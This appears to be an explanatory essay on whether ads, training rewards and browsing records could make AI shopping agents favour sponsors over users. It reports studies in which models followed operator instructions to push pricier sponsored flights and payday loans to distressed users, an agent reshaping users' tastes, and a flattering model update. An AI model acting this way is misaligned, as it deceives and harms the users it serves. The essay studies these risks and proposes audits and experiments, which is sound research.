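In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied whether training can reward a model for changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in the data that the model itself causes. An agent that has to predict what shoppers will buy can learn their tastes, but it can also make those tastes easier to predict, for instance by showing shoppers the same few brands until they stop looking at others.

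Training that rewards only the current step may never lead a model to change the data to its own advantage. But in simulations, Krueger and colleagues found that this could happen when an outer process compared several models over time and copied the more successful ones. Moving the models between groups of users reduced the problem, because a model no longer benefited from the users it had influenced.

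AI companies do something similar when they release several versions of a model and keep the one whose users return most often. So a developer that leaves revenue and engagement out of the training reward may still select for them when it decides which version to release.

#### What sways shopping agents

The way a shop presents its products easily influences shopping agents. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how features of a listing affected the choices of leading models. A product's position on the page had a large effect that differed between models. An "Overall Pick" label made agents much more likely to choose a product, while a "Sponsored" label made them less likely to.

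Rankings and recommendation badges, which the platform also controls, may therefore be more of a concern than openly labelled ads. If a shop gave such badges to its own products, a model trained on records from that shop could learn to prefer those products. The researchers also found that updating a model could shift sales between products even when the catalogue stayed the same.

Small advantages for the user can outweigh some of these biases. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), Chu and Hou asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models always chose well-known brands. But a competitor could overcome this with a rating less than 0.1 stars higher, so the bias mattered most when the products were nearly equal, as in the reward example. Marketing language that appealed to authority, including invented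 clinical evidence, helped a competitor about as much as an extra 0.17 rating points.

Neither study trained a model on browsing records. *LLM Biases* (2026) traces biases toward certain positions and popular items partly to the transformer, the standard design for language models, so a model's preference for the first item in a list is not evidence that it was trained on such records. Training on a platform's records could strengthen these biases, but they would exist without that training.

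### Steering without training

A company can steer a finished model with an instruction in the system prompt, the text the company adds before a conversation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models this way in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. In one test, the model worked for a travel site with sponsors, and a user wanted to fly to Mumbai. The model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another with a comparable schedule for $500 to $700.

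Most of the models favoured the sponsored flight, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time. In another test, when the user asked to book the cheaper flight, GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored one 94% of the time. These results may not apply to the newer models that have since replaced both.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials per model in each test. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1.0%. For the two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero. The table presumably helps because it makes the price difference hard to ignore. But someone who tells a browser agent to buy a ticket may never see the options or think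 to ask for them.

In a harsher test, the operator told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described financial distress. The OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted promotions by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would also count. They inspected 30 replies and estimated that this affected fewer than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support such a low estimate, but the result would still be alarming even if a tenth of the cases were errors.

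Commercial influence can also enter at other points. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes selling advertisers different levels of influence over a model's internal activity while it writes. In experiments, stronger adjustments made the advertiser's brand more prominent in the answers. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines ads in the results that agents get from outside tools, which the agent reads before the user sees anything.

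These methods may also have little effect on a model's scores in ordinary tests of ability. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing chatbots to include ads in their answers lowered their scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks.

A company that wanted its model to favour sponsors would therefore have little need to train it to do so. Training takes longer than giving the model an instruction and is harder to reverse, while an instruction can be changed as soon as an advertiser's contract ends. Unintended effects are the more realistic worry with browsing records, because a developer might train a model on them to improve its skills as an agent, and the model might acquire the platform's preferences as well.

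### What could keep the agent loyal

#### Reputation

The companies have a strong commercial reason to stop their models from favouring sponsors, since users who discover it may leave. Perplexity's reported retreat from ads suggests that executives take this risk seriously. During the first months of ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said few users dismissed the ads. It did not publish those measures, and they would mainly reflect users' reactions to ads they could see.

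Fear of losing its reputation deters a company most effectively from behaviour that users notice. An update to GPT-4o made it flatter users so obviously that people publicly mocked it within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Users are much less likely to notice that an agent picked a slightly worse pair of shoes, especially if it never mentions the better pair. Even a shopper who regrets the purchase can't tell whether the agent favoured a sponsor or made a mistake.

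#### Separating ads from answers

OpenAI runs its ads on separate systems from the ones that write ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one language model reads the chat and identifies suitable ads, an auction sets their placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction. Advertisers cannot change or rank the answers, and by default ChatGPT has no information about which ad the user sees.

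If OpenAI keeps to this design, advertisers have no direct way to influence an answer. But the design doesn't determine what OpenAI rewards when it trains the model. For example, rewarding the model when users return often could change its answers without involving the ad system. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent would exclude some such rewards, but it appears among the company's advertising principles, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps it.

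Users can also bring ads into their chats. If a user clicks "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, OpenAI shares the ad with the model, and the discussion becomes part of the chat. The user's general training setting presumably applies to that chat as it does to others. Such chats are probably a tiny share of the data, and most people who ask about an ad may well be sceptical of it.

OpenAI can also learn what people do after they see an ad. Buchodi recorded traffic from the phones of people who had agreed to take part, and reports in *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system* that shops can install tracking code that sends OpenAI data on which products people view. The system can link those views to an earlier click on an ad in ChatGPT. OpenAI could in principle use such data to calculate how much money a conversation earned, but there is no public evidence that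 it uses this to train its chat models.

#### Rewarding task success

A developer can reward the agent for completing the task and ignore sales. On Microsoft's copies of signed-in websites, for instance, a program can check the result. This works well for cancelling an appointment, which has one correct result. But both the $84 pair of shoes and the $94 pair may satisfy a request for running shoes under $100, so the reward would not distinguish between them. The agent could then follow any preference it had learned from its other training data.

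The developer could add the user's stated priorities to the check, such as the lowest price for a wide fitting. The developer could also penalise the agent for choosing a pair that is worse in every respect than another on the same page. Both rules would work without the company's revenue figures. The agent could still choose between, say, a cheaper pair and a more comfortable one.

#### Outside audits

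Independent researchers can run tests like Wu and colleagues' without a company's cooperation and publish the results for each model, but they need to check the details carefully. In an early version of Maier and colleagues' experiment, the models appeared to favor the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time, when the original study had led the researchers to expect about 65%. The figure was wrong because the model that judged the replies had run out of space before giving its judgment, and auditors who accepted the figure would have reported that the models put users' interests first.

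An outside auditor also usually can't determine why an assistant has a preference. If an assistant favours its owner's shopping service, the cause could be an instruction, the training reward, the browsing records or a bias that all models share. To separate these explanations, the auditor would need to see the system prompt and know what the company trained on.

### How to test browsing records

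No public study or company disclosure appears to show that browsing records have made a model favour its owner's commercial interests. The closest experiments used simulated customers, users' ratings or direct instructions. Testing this would require comparing models that differ only in their training data.

A developer could start with one base model and train several copies of it on the same number of errands:

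| Copy | Training data and reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paid demonstrations and synthetic tasks; reward for task success | Baseline |
| B | Browsing records; same reward | Effect of the records |
| C | Browsing records adjusted to cancel the effects of ranking and defaults; same reward | Whether the platform's own choices caused it |
| D | Browsing records; reward for completed purchases | Effect of a commercial reward |

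The errands for each copy should cover the same kinds of website, or the comparison would partly measure how familiar the agent was with online shopping. To make the data for copy C, the developer would need some records in which the platform showed products in random order. The developer could use those records to estimate how much each position alone attracts clicks, then give less weight to clicks that the position explains.

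All the copies would then make the same purchases on a replica of a shopping site, without any instruction about sponsors. Each purchase would come in two matched versions. The seller that pays the platform would offer the better pair of shoes in one version, where the shopper's interest and the platform's agree, and the worse pair in the other. Prices, fit and reviews would otherwise be the same, and the researchers would randomise the order of the listings. They would have to use real sellers' names, because a model could not have learned to favour a seller that was never in the records.

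The main result would be how often each copy picks the platform's partner when the partner's product is worse for the shopper. If B picks the partner more often than A does, and C does not, the platform's rankings and defaults are the likely cause. If only D does so, the reward is the likely cause. If no copy does so until someone adds an instruction about sponsors, the records are not the cause.

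A small effect would take many purchases to detect. Suppose copy A makes the wrong choice 10% of the time and copy B 11.9%, the increase from a single round in the earlier example. The researchers would need about 4,000 purchases per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to train each copy several times from random starting points, because two versions of a model can prefer different products by chance. To study the whole loop, they could let each copy run errands, add those errands to its training data and repeat the test after every round.

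Only a company with its own browser could run the full experiment on the records it collects. Academics could run a smaller version with volunteers' records, in a test shop where they control the rankings and commissions. That would show whether the effect is possible and roughly how strong it is, but not what effect OpenAI's, Google's or Perplexity's records have, because each company has different defaults, rankings and commercial partners.
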